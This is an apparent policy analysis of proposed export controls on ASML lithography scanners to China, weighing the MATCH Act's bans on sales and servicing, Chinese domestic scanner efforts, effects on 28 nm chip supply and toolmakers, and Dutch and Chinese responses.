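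Scanners can also lose accuracy before they break down. A scanner whose alignment error has grown from 2.5 to 5 nm may still be good enough for some layers of a 28 nm chip, but the error would be a quarter of the gap between the wires of a 7 nm chip. Loss of accuracy would therefore hurt advanced production sooner than one would expect from the number of working scanners.

The outcome depends largely on whether Chinese engineers can replace ASML's engineers. They already upgrade some subsystems, and ASML's Chinese customers and local service staff know the machines well. Obtaining spare lenses and lasers would be much harder. ASML could also continue to do much of the work under the compromise version of the MATCH Act, which requires a licence for servicing instead of banning it, if officials approved enough applications.

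### The case for stopping sales and servicing

Fedasiuk and Torres, of the American Enterprise Institute, want governments to control scanners by measurable features such as aperture, wavelength and overlay, so that sellers don't have to rely on what buyers say they will make. They also want a presumption against sending any advanced scanner to China, and an end to servicing for machines that can make near-frontier chips. According to Lianhe Zaobao, Brown and Khan would ban every immersion scanner, including Nikon's, and use American law against foreign sellers if the Netherlands and Japan refused to cooperate.

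Both groups reason that lithography is the hardest equipment for China to replace. Brown points out that scanners cost far more than other tools and that ASML spends more on research than companies that make many kinds of machine. Dean Ball testified to Congress for the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) that every Huawei AI chip and every unit of Chinese high-bandwidth memory depends on ASML's immersion scanners.

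Supporters also cite the precedent of the EUV ban, which has held since 2019, according to *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026). The comparison is imperfect because China had no EUV machines when that ban began, but it already has hundreds of immersion scanners. A new ban would limit how much Chinese production can grow, but only ending servicing could reduce output from the existing machines.

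Fedasiuk and Torres accept that their plan would cause friction with the Netherlands and that China would probably retaliate. Because Chinese buyers might import a scanner in pieces through other countries, Fedasiuk and Torres also propose controls on vital components. They expect assembling a scanner from parts to be much harder than buying a whole one.

### Would a ban speed up Chinese scanners?

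ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry expert quoted in the article, expects domestic lithography equipment to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030. Dassen's argument could still be right even though ASML would lose sales under the act and Chinese state media have reason to present export controls as futile.

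China wanted to make its own scanners long before the United States restricted its access to foreign ones. The Made in China 2025 industrial plan, published in 2015, called for domestic immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030, according to CSIS. Chinese companies missed the immersion target even though the government had made those scanners a priority. Supporters of a ban can reasonably conclude that China is already trying as hard as it can.

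A government target does not give a toolmaker customers. ASML developed EUV by working closely with TSMC, and a Chinese toolmaker also needs a capable fab to run its machines, find their faults and put up with poor results. SMIC has little reason to do that while it can buy ASML's NXT:1980i scanner. Chinese companies' share of the domestic market for chipmaking tools rose quickly after American export controls tightened. Stockpiling and government pressure make it hard to tell how much of that rise the controls caused, but they probably did push some fabs towards Chinese suppliers. A ban on scanner sales to China would probably have the same effect.

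Shanghai Aishengna plans to make about 20 immersion scanners in 2027. If it then doubled its output every year, it would make a total of 300 by the end of 2030. Even if these machines were as good as ASML's, that would be fewer than the 360 China would import over the same four years at its 2024–25 rate. A ban on exporting these scanners to China could speed up Chinese development but still reduce the country's chip output for most of a decade.

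### The cost to ordinary chips and to toolmakers

China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. The Economist warns that China could not expand this production without new DUV machines, so supplies would tighten. Supplies of older types of memory chip, which manufacturers were counting on new Chinese production to make cheaper, would tighten too.

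The effect on 28 nm chips could be worse if fabs moved scanners to advanced lines. Suppose a 28 nm wafer needs ten immersion exposures and a 7 nm wafer needs 50. Fabs would then lose five 28 nm wafers for every 7 nm wafer they gained. An exemption for 28 nm fabs would avoid this but recreate the present gap in export controls, because the same scanner can make both chips.

Chinese scanners could fill part of the need. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* suggests that they might be good enough for memory, storage controllers and other supporting chips, even if they can't compete with ASML's on advanced processors. Their makers are aiming at 28 nm first. But about 25 machines are due by the end of 2027, too few to replace imports of 90 a year, at least at first. Fabs elsewhere could also expand, but they would need several years and prices high enough to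 justify the investment.

Toolmakers' losses from ending sales to China would depend on how much they could sell elsewhere. China provided 19 percent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a larger share of Applied Materials' and Tokyo Electron's. The Economist notes that Chinese sales help fund the research that keeps these companies ahead. ASML expects demand to exceed its output in 2027 and 2028, so for a while it could probably sell other customers many of the scanners China would have bought. It would find it harder to replace that revenue in a downturn, or to win back Chinese customers who had switched to a local supplier.

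The Economist concludes that the act would harm Western companies while doing little to slow China's push for self-sufficiency. That is compatible with the case for a ban, because China might replace its imported tools sooner and still make far fewer AI chips in the meantime.

### Would ending ASML's service hand over its technology?

The pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein objects to a ban for a different reason. If ASML had to stop maintaining its roughly 350 scanners in China, Aishengna could take over the work, hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and collect their operating data. The engineer argues that a Chinese company could then learn to build the banned models itself, and that the US government could not undo this.

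The engineer also thinks that limited sales protect the West, because a fab that can buy a reliable ASML scanner won't give a new supplier the chance to improve. Even Nikon can't get its scanners into advanced fabs. The engineer expects time to favor Washington, since China will not develop good scanners quickly and the chips it makes with its present ones will become obsolete.

Part of the danger already exists, because Chinese engineers can take apart scanners they own, and the team building the EUV prototype in Shenzhen has used parts from older ASML machines. Ending the service would mainly add operating data and the experience of maintaining hundreds of machines in working fabs. That could be valuable, especially to Aishengna, whose main weakness is the lack of such experience, but it is hard for outsiders to judge how valuable. ASML may be able to delete or encrypt some of the data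 before it leaves, and Aishengna would learn less from scanners that drift out of alignment than from well-run ones.

Even if the engineer is right about servicing, governments could block sales of new scanners and let ASML keep repairing the old ones. That would keep the data from Aishengna and stop the fleet from growing. But it would give up the chance to reduce the output of existing machines, and it would still encourage fabs to try Chinese scanners for new lines.

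The argument about obsolescence depends on whether China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Brown and Khan are concerned with total computing power, and a country with enough electricity and wafers can run older chips in very large clusters. The engineer's argument is stronger for phones and laptops, where a buyer can't add a thousand more processors.

### The Dutch and Chinese governments

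In November 2026, the Dutch government formally rejected the MATCH Act, the US bill that would impose the controls, citing Dutch sovereignty and the risks to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government told Politico the act's reach was unacceptable between partners. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," where ASML has its headquarters. The European Commission has also called on Congress to drop the bill.

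The Netherlands already restricts exports it considers dangerous, including EUV machines and the better immersion scanners, so its dispute with Washington is partly about who decides what to restrict. An agreement that left Dutch officials in charge of licences might therefore be easier to reach than one that copied American rules. But the MATCH Act would require Dutch controls to have the same practical effect as American ones, so Dutch officials would have little room to reach a different judgement about 28 nm fabs.

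ASML could face penalties under China's 2026 decrees if it stopped servicing scanners that it had agreed to maintain. China could also restrict exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts, as it did in 2025. The ChinaTalk interview discusses whether a gradual, long-term restriction on scanners would be less likely to provoke retaliation than a sudden one. A gradual restriction would also give Chinese fabs more time to stockpile, as they did before the Dutch government extended its licensing to the NXT:1980i in 2024.
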